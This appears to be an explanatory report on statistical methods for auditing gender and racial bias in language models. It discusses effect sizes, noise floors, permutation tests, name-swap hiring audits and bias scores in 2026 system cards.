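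The tutorial draws on generalizability theory, a framework for judging how far a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others. It concludes that agreement between runs shows only that a result is stable for that prompt and that model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that averaging over more items, prompts and repetitions reduces the error from each, but cannot remove the effect of using only one temperature or one model. To address that, the researcher has to repeat the test with other temperatures or models.

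### A fixed gap and a shrinking spread

Even when the auditor has settled on a unit, d depends on how narrowly the model answers. If women average 0.4 points more than men on a five-point scale, and the scores follow normal curves, d and the overlap are:

| Standard deviation within each group | d | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 32% |
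| 0.1 | 4.0 | 5% |

Temperature can change both the spread and the gap. In a hypothetical model that rates every candidate either 3 or 4, the raw score of "4" is half a unit above that of "3" for a woman's name and half a unit below it for a man's. At a temperature of 1, the average gap is 0.24 points and d is 0.5. At 0.25, the gap is 0.76 points and d is 2.35. Near zero, every woman gets a 4 and every man a 3, so the gap is a full point and d is undefined because the spread is zero. Lowering the temperature can also remove the gap. If the raw score of "4" is instead above that of "3" by 1.5 units for women and 0.5 for men, everyone gets a 4 near zero.

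Software can also narrow the spread by accident. Lin warns that some research programs store a model's answer and return the stored copy when they receive the same query again. Ten runs would then produce ten identical answers, and the model would look perfectly consistent.

Lin is more generally concerned that language models often vary less than people do, which inflates effect sizes and makes small samples look sufficient. With a gap of 0.4 points and a spread of 0.6, a researcher needs about 35 subjects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but with a spread of 0.2, five in each group are enough. A researcher who used a model's answers to plan a study of people would recruit far too few participants.

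Human samples also differ in spread, though usually by less. Lee and Ashton (2016), in *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100*, collected about 100,000 responses to an online personality questionnaire. Many respondents found it through newspaper articles about manipulative personalities, and their standard deviations differed from those of earlier visitors by about 10% on two of the six traits and 7% on another. The audit described next used the same questionnaire, and the spread for its widest combination of model and language was twice that for its narrowest.

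### Claude's d of 2.04 in Korean

In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models attribute different personalities to women and men. In January 2026 they queried three models built mainly for English (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three built mainly for East Asian languages (DeepSeek's reasoning model, the Japanese-market model Syn-Pro and the Korean HyperCLOVA X). All six are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

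The prompt cast the model as a hiring manager who had decided to hire "Candidate A", and gave no information about the candidate except sex. The model then rated the candidate on the 100 statements of the HEXACO questionnaire, which measures honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Each run shuffled the statements and the meaning of the numbers on the six-point answer scale, so "1" might mean "strongly agree" in one run and "disagree" in another. The researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale. They collected 400 runs for each combination of model, language (English, Korean, Japanese or Chinese) and sex, at a temperature of 1, for a total of 19,200 completed questionnaires and 1.92 million ratings.

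Emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality, showed by far the largest differences. For comparison, Choi and colleagues used sex differences in self-reports from 48 countries. They subtracted the men's average from the women's, so a positive d here means that women scored higher. The table gives d for emotionality, followed in brackets by the raw gap in points on the five-point scale:

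| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.49 (0.41) | 2.04 (0.41) | 1.72 (0.53) | 1.52 (0.36) |
| GPT | 1.76 (0.43) | 0.93 (0.23) | 1.47 (0.42) | 1.35 (0.35) |
| Gemini | 0.80 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.12) | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.81 (0.23) |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.06) | 0.52 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.03) |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.21) | 0.32 (0.10) |
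| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.16 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.03) | 0.18 (0.06) |
| People's self-reports | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |

The most striking result is Claude's d of 2.04 in Korean, five times the value among Koreans. Choi and colleagues also stress the range of d across models and languages, from 0.06 to 2.04. This is about 2.5 times as wide as the range across the 48 countries, from 0.41 in South Korea to 1.19 in Argentina.

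The raw gaps in the table, in points, were calculated for this report by multiplying each d by the average spread within the sexes, which Choi and colleagues list in an appendix. Claude's gap is 2.042 × 0.201 = 0.410 in Korean and 1.486 × 0.279 = 0.415 in English. These are practically the same, so Claude's higher d in Korean comes entirely from the narrower spread of its answers. The paper's own figures confirm the calculation. The paper reports Claude's Korean averages as 3.224 for women and 2.813 for men, and its mean raw gaps match those in the table, at 0.33 points for the three English-centred models and 0.08 for the other three.

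None of the three English-centred models has a larger raw gap in Korean than in English, and GPT's Korean gap is only about half the size of its English one. Much of Claude's fivefold excess over the Korean baseline therefore comes from its narrow spread and the unusually small sex difference that Koreans report. Japanese is a better candidate for amplification, since Claude and Gemini both have larger raw gaps in Japanese than in English.

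Roughly converting the human figures to points changes the comparison further. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, a study of about 800 people, reports a standard deviation in emotionality of 0.56 among women and 0.49 among men. If Koreans and Americans vary about as much, their self-reported gaps are around 0.22 and 0.51 points. Claude's gap in Korean would then be about 1.9 times the human one instead of five times, and its gap in English would be smaller than the American one, although its d is 1.5 times as large. The span across all models and languages would be about 1.2 times the human span. These estimates assume the same spread in every country, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but no plausible human spread would restore the fivefold ratio.

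Claude's d of 2.04 still measures how reliably the word "female" changes the description. The woman came out as more emotional in 92.8% of the runs, about what two normal curves with that d would produce if each woman's run were paired with a man's. The raw gap measures the size of the change, which is less than half a point on a five-point scale.

### How robust is the result?

Choi and colleagues checked that the Korean result did not depend on a few questions. Women scored higher on all 16 emotionality statements, by 0.24 to 0.61 points, and d was between 1.00 and 1.44 on each of the four components. These checks make a scoring error very unlikely. The spread also depends on how many statements are combined. The average gap on a single statement is 0.41 points, the same as on the whole scale, but the average d for a single statement is only 0.71. Chance variation in single answers partly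 cancels out over 16 statements, so the whole-scale score has a smaller spread and a larger d.

They also recalculated d with a pooled standard deviation. Claude's value in Korean stayed at 2.04, but the mean for the English-centred models fell from 1.27 to 0.88. The second calculation most likely also counted differences between models and languages as spread, which would have changed the unit of analysis. Pooling the two sexes cannot explain such a drop, because both groups have 400 runs and their spreads are probably similar.

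The 95% confidence interval for Claude in Korean runs from 1.88 to 2.21. Choi and colleagues calculated it by resampling the runs, so it covers chance variation between answers to one prompt, but not the effect of describing the job differently or using another version of Claude or another translation. Translation can change what a statement means. For example, one English statement is about fear of travelling in bad weather, while the Korean version specifies travel by plane.

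The shuffled answer scale might explain part of the difference between models. A model that sometimes confused the numbers would give more scattered scores, with an average closer to the middle of the scale, which would reduce both its raw gap and its d. HyperCLOVA X has the widest average spread and the smallest values of d, which is consistent with such confusion, but a model that did not stereotype could produce much the same results.

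Choi and colleagues argue that telling the models the candidate had been hired did not weaken the stereotype, even though evidence of competence often does so among people. Their design cannot support this claim because every prompt included the hiring decision, so they could not compare the models' responses with and without it.

### Comparing model ratings with people's self-reports

Choi and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem with the human baseline, which is that the models rated someone else while the people in the 48 countries rated themselves. They compare only the size of the sex differences and do not claim that the two kinds of rating measure the same thing. Lee and Ashton's data are somewhat reassuring, because the sex difference in emotionality among their students was similar in self-reports (d = 1.23) and in ratings by acquaintances (d = 1.28). But those acquaintances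 had known the person for five years on average, whereas the models were given only the candidate's sex. A closer comparison would have people rate a stranger knowing only that person's sex.

The two denominators also describe different things. Among people, the spread reflects lasting differences between individuals. In the audit, it reflects how much a model's description of the same imaginary candidate changes from run to run, so 400 runs give 400 descriptions of one candidate. Treating runs as people is a linking hypothesis, the term Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) use in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* for an assumption that maps a model's outputs onto a measure of human behaviour. They point out that a good match under one linking hypothesis may vanish under another.

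Models also vary too little when asked to imitate many different people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with records of people playing economic games and answering a personality questionnaire. For seven of the best performers, it divided the standard deviation of the model's predictions by that of the human answers and averaged this ratio over nine tasks. The six general-purpose models had average ratios between 0.53 (Claude Opus 5) and 0.70 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages even though it had the narrowest spread. If a model exactly reproduced the gap between the averages of two human groups but had only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human spread within each group, its d would be 1.4 to 1.9 times the human value.

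Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 0.93 but ranked only 18th of the 20 models at predicting what individual people did. A model's answers can vary about as much as people's do while the model still mispredicts which people give which answers. Increasing the variation, for instance by raising the temperature, would therefore not by itself make the model's answers a better stand-in for a human population.

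### What to report beside d

An auditor who reports d should also give the raw gap in the scale's units, the spread in each group, the settings and the unit of analysis. The settings include the exact version of the model and the date, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Lin also asks for the full prompts, the unprocessed outputs and the number of independent units, such as names or prompts, in each comparison.

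Claude Opus 4.5, queried in Korean in January 2026 at a temperature of 1, gave women an average emotionality score of 3.22 and men 2.81 on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.41 and the standard deviations were 0.21 and 0.20, so d was 2.04. The unit of analysis was the run, with 400 runs per sex, all based on one prompt template and one translation.

When comparing models or languages, it also helps to divide every raw gap by the same standard deviation. Dividing by the human standard deviation of about 0.53 from the decision-making study gives Claude a gap of 0.78 in Korean, 0.79 in English and 1.00 in Japanese.

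## How do auditors tell a group difference from a model's own randomness?

A chatbot's answers to the same question vary, so its answers to a woman and a man will usually differ even if their names have no effect. An auditor therefore needs to know whether answers given to different groups differ more than answers given to the same group. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical technique, expresses this comparison as a ratio:

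F = variation between the group averages / variation within the groups

The formula scales both quantities so that F averages about 1 when the groups do not truly differ. For two groups of n independent scores each, F equals n × d² / 2. Suppose an auditor observes a d of 0.5. With ten scores per group, F is 1.25, a value that chance alone reaches or exceeds 28% of the time. With 100 per group, F is 12.5, which chance alone reaches or exceeds in about one in 2,000 audits. The observed difference is the same size in both cases, but the larger F is stronger evidence that the groups truly differ.

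The formula needs numerical scores, but many AI systems produce text or yes-or-no decisions. For these systems, auditors make the same comparison using other measures of how much two outputs differ.

### Comparing long answers

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes FiSCo, a method for long answers. It tests one question at a time. The auditor writes several versions of the question for each group, identical except for the name or stated age, and collects an answer to each. A second language model splits every answer into separate claims. For each pair of answers, it then checks whether the second answer supports each claim in the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and repeats the check with the two answers swapped.

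The similarity of two answers is a weighted share of their claims:

S = (α × supported + β × neither + γ × contradicted) / all claims

Xu and colleagues set α to 1 and the other weights to 0, so S is the share of the two answers' claims that the other answer supports. If answer A makes five claims and B supports three of them, and B makes four claims and A supports three of them, S is 6/9, or 0.67.

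Checking claims catches differences that similar wording can hide. In one example, a female software engineer plans a master's degree in computer science and a male engineer plans one in engineering management. The similarity of the two sentences is 0.95 out of 1 by BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, but 0.27 by FiSCo's measure.

Ten answers from each of two groups make 100 pairs of answers from different groups and 90 pairs from the same group. FiSCo uses Welch's t-test to compare the average similarity of the two sets of pairs. The test divides the gap between the two averages by its standard error and does not assume equal variances. If the gap is significant at the 0.05 level, FiSCo flags the question as potentially biased.

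Xu and colleagues first validated the similarity measure. When human annotators judged which of two answers was closer to a third, the measure matched their judgments 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best alternative. They then tested the whole method, FiSCo, on answers that GPT-4o wrote for different personas. For each question, they had two sets of ten answers for one persona and a third set for another persona. FiSCo should find no difference between the first two sets and should distinguish both from the third. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing.

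The average hides a high rate of false alarms. FiSCo detected about 75% of the real differences between personas, but it also reported a difference in 33–37% of the comparisons where the persona was the same. A test at the 0.05 level should report a difference in about 5% of those comparisons. The real differences were also large. One case compared a woman who was a recent graduate with a man who was a middle-aged professional with over ten years of experience. A difference caused by gender alone would probably be harder to detect.

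These error rates make FiSCo's results for actual models hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the share of questions flagged ranged from 5% (Claude 3 Sonnet, gender) to 37% (Mistral 7B, race). That whole range is compatible with the false-alarm rate in the validation. However, the flag rates may not be directly comparable with the false-alarm rate, because the model tests used a temperature of 0. At that setting, answers within a group differ mainly because the names differ, with little variation from sampling.

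Xu and colleagues also conclude that racial bias was the most prominent, but its average rate across the nine models was 20.7%, compared with 20.1% for gender and 18.4% for age. Their finding that larger models are less biased holds for the two Mistral models, but the larger Llama 3 model did worse than the smaller one on age and race.

### Shuffling the group labels

The t-test itself is a likely cause of the false alarms. It treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, although they come from only 20 answers and each answer appears in 19 pairs. A permutation test avoids this assumption. The auditor keeps the answers as they are and repeatedly shuffles the group labels at random, recalculating the gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

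Suppose a model recommends either a technical or a management course, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It recommends the technical course to eight of ten women and three of ten men. The answers match in 38 of the 100 pairs between groups and 53 of the 90 pairs within them. A permutation test gives p = 0.07, because 12,892 of the 184,756 ways to divide the 20 answers into two groups of ten produce a gap between these match rates at least this large. Welch's t-test on the same similarities gives p = 0.004, which makes the evidence of bias look stronger than it is.

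Even so, the shared answers can't explain why a third of FiSCo's same-persona comparisons were false alarms. An answer unlike all the others lowers the average similarity between groups and within groups by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. If women and men in the example were equally likely to get either course, the t-test would give a p-value below 0.05 in 4.1% of audits, close to the correct 5%. But all of those p-values would also be below 0.01, which should happen in only 1% of audits, so the t-test would exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

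A more likely cause is that the answers within each set resembled one another for some reason other than the persona. This would happen, for example, if GPT-4o had written all ten answers in a set in one reply. Shuffling individual answers would not solve that problem, because it would separate answers from the same set.

The auditor should shuffle whatever the design assigned to the groups. In the previous section's invented audit, with ten women's names, ten men's names and 500 runs per name, that means shuffling the 20 names between the two groups and keeping each name's 500 scores together. If every CV appears once under a woman's name and once under a man's, the auditor can randomly swap the two labels within each CV. A permutation test also shows when there is too little data. With three names per group, there are only ten ways to divide them, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

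### Decisions and the noise floor

When a model makes a decision, an auditor can count how often changing an irrelevant detail changes the outcome. The share of cases in which it does is the flip rate. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, measured it for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of them older than the strongest models of December 2026. Their benchmark, ICE-Guard, contains 3,000 short cases from ten fields such as hiring, lending and criminal justice. Each case has two versions, which differ in one of three ways:

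- **Demographics:** the name changes, for example from James Smith to Jamal Washington.
- **Prestige:** a study comes from Harvard Medical School or from a community college.
- **Framing:** 95% of patients survived an operation, or 5% died.

In the main test, each model judged about 300 cases. The average flip rate was 2.2% for demographics, 5.8% for prestige and 5.0% for framing.

Some decisions would have changed anyway. To estimate how many, Basu and Chakraborty made 300 control pairs whose two versions differed only in punctuation or in one word swapped for a synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant". About 5% of the decisions flipped. This is the noise floor, the amount of change to expect when nothing relevant has changed.

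By this standard, only prestige exceeds the floor on average, and only slightly. The clearest effects are in finance, where 22.6% of decisions flipped with prestige and 20.4% with framing. The averages for the other nine fields are about 3.9% for prestige and 3.3% for framing. Some of the prestige flips may also be reasonable. In one case, a recommendation to buy a stock comes from either JP Morgan's top analyst or an amateur investor's blog, and the source is arguably relevant evidence.

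Basu and Chakraborty conclude from the low demographic flip rates that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. Changing the name rarely changed the decision in these cases, with about 24 flips in nearly 1,100 pairs. The fact that the rates were below the noise floor adds little to this evidence. Randomness affects the name pairs too, so if names had no effect, these pairs should flip as often as the control pairs, but they flipped less than half as often. The control pairs probably overstated the noise, perhaps because replacing a word with a synonym slightly changed the meaning of some cases.

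A single noise floor also cannot be right for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only four of its 300 decisions across all three kinds of swap. If its true noise floor were 5%, we would expect about 15 changes, and the chance of four or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. If a model's floor is 1%, changing 4% of its decisions when demographics are swapped would be a sign of bias, but the model would pass a test that assumes a 5% floor. The best way to measure the floor is to run each unchanged case twice on the same model at the same settings.

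Even with a correct floor, an audit can miss bias, because the flip rate doesn't measure the direction in which decisions change. The table shows what happens when changing an applicant's name changes the probability that a model accepts them.

| Chance of acceptance with name A | Chance of acceptance with name B | Flips between two runs with name A | Flips between names A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
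| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 18% | 14% |
| 99% | 94% | 2% | 7% |

In the second row, name B raises the chance of acceptance by ten points without changing the flip rate. In the third, it raises the chance by five points, and the flip rate falls below the noise floor because the decisions have become more predictable. The comparison works well in the last row, where decisions are nearly certain to begin with. This is the more usual situation at the low temperatures Basu and Chakraborty used, but borderline cases can still be noisy.

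Auditors can solve this problem by counting how many flips favor each group. Randomness alone should produce about equal numbers in each direction. If 18 of the 24 demographic flips had favored the same group, for instance, a split at least that uneven would have about a 2% probability of occurring by chance, even though the flip rate is far below the floor.

Basu and Chakraborty describe two further checks. One compares each swap with 20 random word changes in the same part of the same case, which is a better control than a single floor for all models. A swap "wins" when it changes the decision and the random changes do so less often, and the check requires wins in more than 55% of cases. But under the published formula, a swap that leaves the decision unchanged can't win, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate, which was far below 55% in every field studied. The threshold would make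 sense only if the formula treated ties differently.

The other check compared the models' explanations for the two decisions in each flip. The explanations differed in meaning in 80% of the 140 flips, which Basu and Chakraborty take as evidence of genuine bias. However, a model that reached different decisions by chance would probably also give different reasons for them.

### Differences that appear only over many chats

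Direction is central to the method of *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2025). First-person fairness means fairness to the person using a chatbot, rather than to people the chatbot evaluates for someone else. ChatGPT can remember users' names, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers generated new answers to the opening messages of real chats, as if the user had a typically female or typically male name. They made similar comparisons between racial groups. GPT-4o then judged each pair of answers without knowing which answer went with which name. It had to choose whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. Hiding the names was important because, in earlier trials that revealed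 them, GPT-4o labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the names.

One message asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose that ChatGPT chooses each meaning half the time for everyone. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, the opposite will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of forward ones. If women get education projects with probability a and men with probability b, the result is

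a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

which is the average gap between the groups. Random variation no longer inflates the estimate, although it still makes the estimate less precise.

The study covered o1-mini, o1-preview and four GPT models (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo, 4o and 4o mini). Newer models have since surpassed all six. In a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs for each model. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the other models stayed below 1% on every task.

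Across 66 tasks, pairs that looked stereotyped were rare for GPT-4o mini, but reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common. If chance produces both equally often, it accounts for about a tenth of the pairs that looked stereotyped, and the names account for the rest.

An effect this rare takes a large sample to detect. With a net rate of 0.1% and one reverse stereotype for every ten forward ones, an auditor would need roughly 9,500 pairs for an 80% chance of finding it. Eloundou and colleagues used 20,000 random chats and compared four pairs of answers for each. They also had a check that the method could detect bias where more was likely, using versions of four models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On a selection of tasks, stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in these versions as in the final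 versions.

Some differences were invisible in any single chat. The researchers asked GPT-4o to propose features that might distinguish the answers given to women from those given to men, then tested the features on a large set of chats. In 100,000 chats with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o picked the woman's answer as the one with simpler language 52.1% of the time, counting ties as half. For normal curves, this corresponds to a d of about 0.07 and an overlap of 97%. With that many chats, the chance error in the 52.1% figure is at most about 0.3 points either way, so randomness can't explain the gap from 50%.

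A large sample does not correct the grader's errors. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with human judges' average ratings for gender stereotypes, but at only 0.48 for simpler language. In one pair of answers about a grammar mistake, GPT-4o rated one answer as certainly simpler, while a small majority of people chose the other. The 52.1% is good evidence that the answers differed, but weaker evidence that readers would find the answers to women simpler.

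Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality between groups. To conclude that quality was practically equal, they would have needed an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

### Bias scores in the 2026 system cards

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, includes a version of the first-person fairness test. The test compares answers to users with male and female names on more than 600 prompts where GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias, again with GPT-4o as the grader. The card reports each model's result as a single average, called harm_overall.

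OpenAI divides the measured rate by ten to obtain this average, because it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary use. That factor may not suit GPT-5.6. The prompts that produced the most bias in GPT-4o mini may not produce the most in another model, so a newer model could score well on them and still show bias elsewhere. A single average also doesn't show whether the bias is small on every prompt or large on a few.

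Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which covers age, race, gender, disability and other attributes. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other version adds a sentence that makes the answer clear. The bias score is positive if a model's errors tend to follow stereotypes and negative if they tend to contradict them.

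| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 0.52% | 72.4% | 1.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 0.10% | 84.5% | −1.80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 0.07% | 72.1% | −1.37% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 0.01% | 84.6% | −1.61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 1.41% | 88.1% | −0.67% |

The bias scores are all close to zero, but they have to be read alongside accuracy. On ambiguous questions, the usual BBQ score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that contradict the stereotype. Sonnet 5 wrongly named a person only 1.4% of the time, so its score could not have exceeded 1.4%. Its score of 0.52% means that about 69% of those wrong answers followed the stereotype, compared with about 78% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 therefore improved mainly by guessing less often, and its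 remaining guesses still leaned towards stereotypes.

Sonnet 5's lower accuracy on the clear questions came almost entirely from saying the answer could not be determined when the text gave it. Anthropic explains that the model made this mistake slightly more often when the correct answer contradicted a stereotype, which made the bias score positive. For example, it was slightly less likely to say that a young man had trouble remembering something than to say the same of an old man.

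The card gives the BBQ results as averages without margins of error, although it includes margins for many other tests, such as those on child safety and self-harm. The fall in the ambiguous bias score from 1.41% to 0.52% would be too large to attribute to chance if the test used 10,000 independent questions, but not if it used 1,000. Opposite biases could also cancel out in the averages, for instance if errors followed stereotypes about age but contradicted those about race. Anthropic ran the test with extended thinking turned off, but Sonnet 5 has it on by default, so the scores may not describe the model as most people use it.

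## Can a system with no average gap still treat individuals differently?

An AI system can give two groups the same average score and still score every individual differently when the name on the file changes. Suppose a model gives ten job applicants the scores 1 to 10 under one set of names. With another set of names, it reverses the ranking, so the applicant who had 10 gets 1, the applicant who had 9 gets 2, and so on. The ten scores are the same in both cases, so d is zero, the variance ratio is 1 and the overlap is 100%. But every applicant's score has changed, by five points on average.

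These measures miss the reversal because they compare two distributions without tracking which scores belong to the same applicant. That information is in the correlation, r, between applicants' scores under the two names. If both sets have the same average and the same standard deviation, then

standard deviation of the changes = standard deviation of the scores × √(2 × (1 − r))

When the scores have a standard deviation of 15, the changes have a standard deviation of 2.1 points if r is 0.99, 6.7 if r is 0.9 and 15 if r is 0.5. The average gap is zero in all three cases.

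### What two approval rates reveal

The same problem arises with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 applicants under name A and 50 under name B. At most 50 of the 60 can also have approval under B, so at least ten have it only under A. The number can't exceed 50, because only 50 applicants fail under B. For any approval rates p under A and q under B,

max(0, p − q) ≤ share approved only under A ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

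If the approval rate is 50% under both names, the share of applicants approved only under name A can be anything from zero to 50%. If that share is 50%, every applicant gets opposite decisions under the two names.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applies these bounds to experiments in which a company shows each user one of two versions of a website. If half the users click on each version, the average effect is zero, but the effect on individuals is unknown. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked on the old version from clicking and led everyone else to click. In a milder case, where each user's responses to the two versions are independent, a quarter of users would click only on the old version. Kallus therefore argues that a change with no average effect can't be called harmless.

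More data of the same kind would not narrow the bounds, because they already assume that the company knows both rates exactly. Randomly assigning users to the versions would not narrow them either. As *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains, randomization provides no information about how the two outcomes are related within the same person. The true value equals one of the bounds only in extreme cases, but the rates alone can't show where it falls between them.

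Background information can narrow the range. If a model approves 95% of strong CVs and 5% of weak ones under either name, and half the CVs are strong, the share approved only under A can't exceed 5%. Background information can also expose biases that cancel out in the overall rate. Suppose half the applicants want engineering jobs and half want nursing jobs. For engineering, the model approves 60% under men's names and 50% under women's. For nursing, the rates are reversed. The overall rate is 55% for both, but the model must give at least 10% of applicants different decisions under the two names.

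### Seeing both outcomes

Psychologists who study sex differences have to rely on these bounds, because nobody can take a test as a woman and then again as a man with everything else unchanged. A name-swap audit doesn't need them, because it records the model's decision on the same CV under both names. Field experiments on human employers can rarely do this, since a recruiter who received the same CV twice under different names would probably notice.

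The auditor still sees one file under two names, not one person as a member of two groups. A name can also suggest class and culture, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. If a particular CV has a 50% chance of approval under one name and 60% under another, an auditor would need roughly 390 runs per name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because a model's answers vary from run to run. An auditor can afford that many runs with a language model but can't test a recruiter this way.

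### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between 2023 and April 2026, all older or smaller than the strongest models of December 2026. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each job. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model, run at temperature 0, received one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to inviting them to a phone interview.

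Gao and colleagues compared the decisions with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-coded applicant got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-coded applicant did. The average gap is (b − c) divided by the number of pairs, and the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. GPT-3.5-turbo's is 186 and GPT-5.4-mini's is 0.6.

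GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favored White-coded applicants. Nine of the others significantly favored Black-coded applicants and four showed no significant gap. The table gives six of the 14, with the gap as the White-coded rate minus the Black-coded rate:

| Model | Callback rate | Average gap (points) | Yes only for White-coded name | Yes only for Black-coded name | Pairs that differ |
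|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | 3.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-oss-120b have the same average gap, but GPT-oss-120b changed its decision in three times as many pairs. Gemma-4-31B has a larger gap than either and changed the fewest decisions of all 14 models. Ranking these three models by average gap would therefore make Gemma look worst, even though its decisions depended least on the applicant's name.

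The gender results show the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored women by only 0.03 percentage points, but its decisions differed in 3,759 of 48,048 pairs, 1,886 in the woman's favor and 1,873 in the man's.

GPT-5.4-mini has almost no racial gap, but its decisions differed in 1,775 pairs, compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues describe OpenAI's models as having moved towards neutrality, which is true of the average. Whether individual decisions became more or less sensitive to the name depends on whether the auditor counts the pairs that differed or the share of rejections that became acceptances under the other name. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, so it had few rejections to reverse. Its callback rates imply that it rejected about 2,420 Black-coded applicants, and it accepted 953 of them (about 39%) under the paired White-coded name. It rejected about 1,910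 White-coded applicants and accepted 443 of them (about 23%) under the Black-coded name. For GPT-5.4-mini, both shares are about 17%. A rejection by the older model was therefore more likely to depend on the name, even though fewer of its pairs differed.

The same calculation gives the most striking figure for GPT-oss-120b, which accepted so few applicants that about 45% of them would have been rejected under the paired name. This figure needs caution because the model's callback rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same jobs and similar applicants. Something other than the applicants must have changed between the tests.

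Instability also makes a bias in one direction harder to detect. The chance error in the average gap grows with the number of pairs that differ, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.2 points for Gemma-4-31B and ±0.44 points for GPT-oss-120b. With 24,024 pairs, a true gap of 0.3 points would usually be significant for Gemma but usually not for GPT-oss-120b, so the model with more erratic decisions would be more likely to pass a test of the average gap.

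### Race, the name or chance?

We can't attribute all of these changed decisions to race. Gao and colleagues did not test swaps between two White-coded names or two Black-coded names, so some decisions may have changed because the model reacts to any new name. Others may have changed by chance, since a model can occasionally give different answers to identical requests even at a temperature of 0.

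If race had no effect, b and c should be about equal, so GPT-3.5-turbo's surplus of 510 pairs favoring White-coded names is good evidence of racial bias. The other 886 pairs split evenly between the two directions and could have any of these causes. They could include more racial bias if the model favors White-coded names for some jobs and Black-coded names for others. GPT-5.4-mini's surplus is only 33 pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

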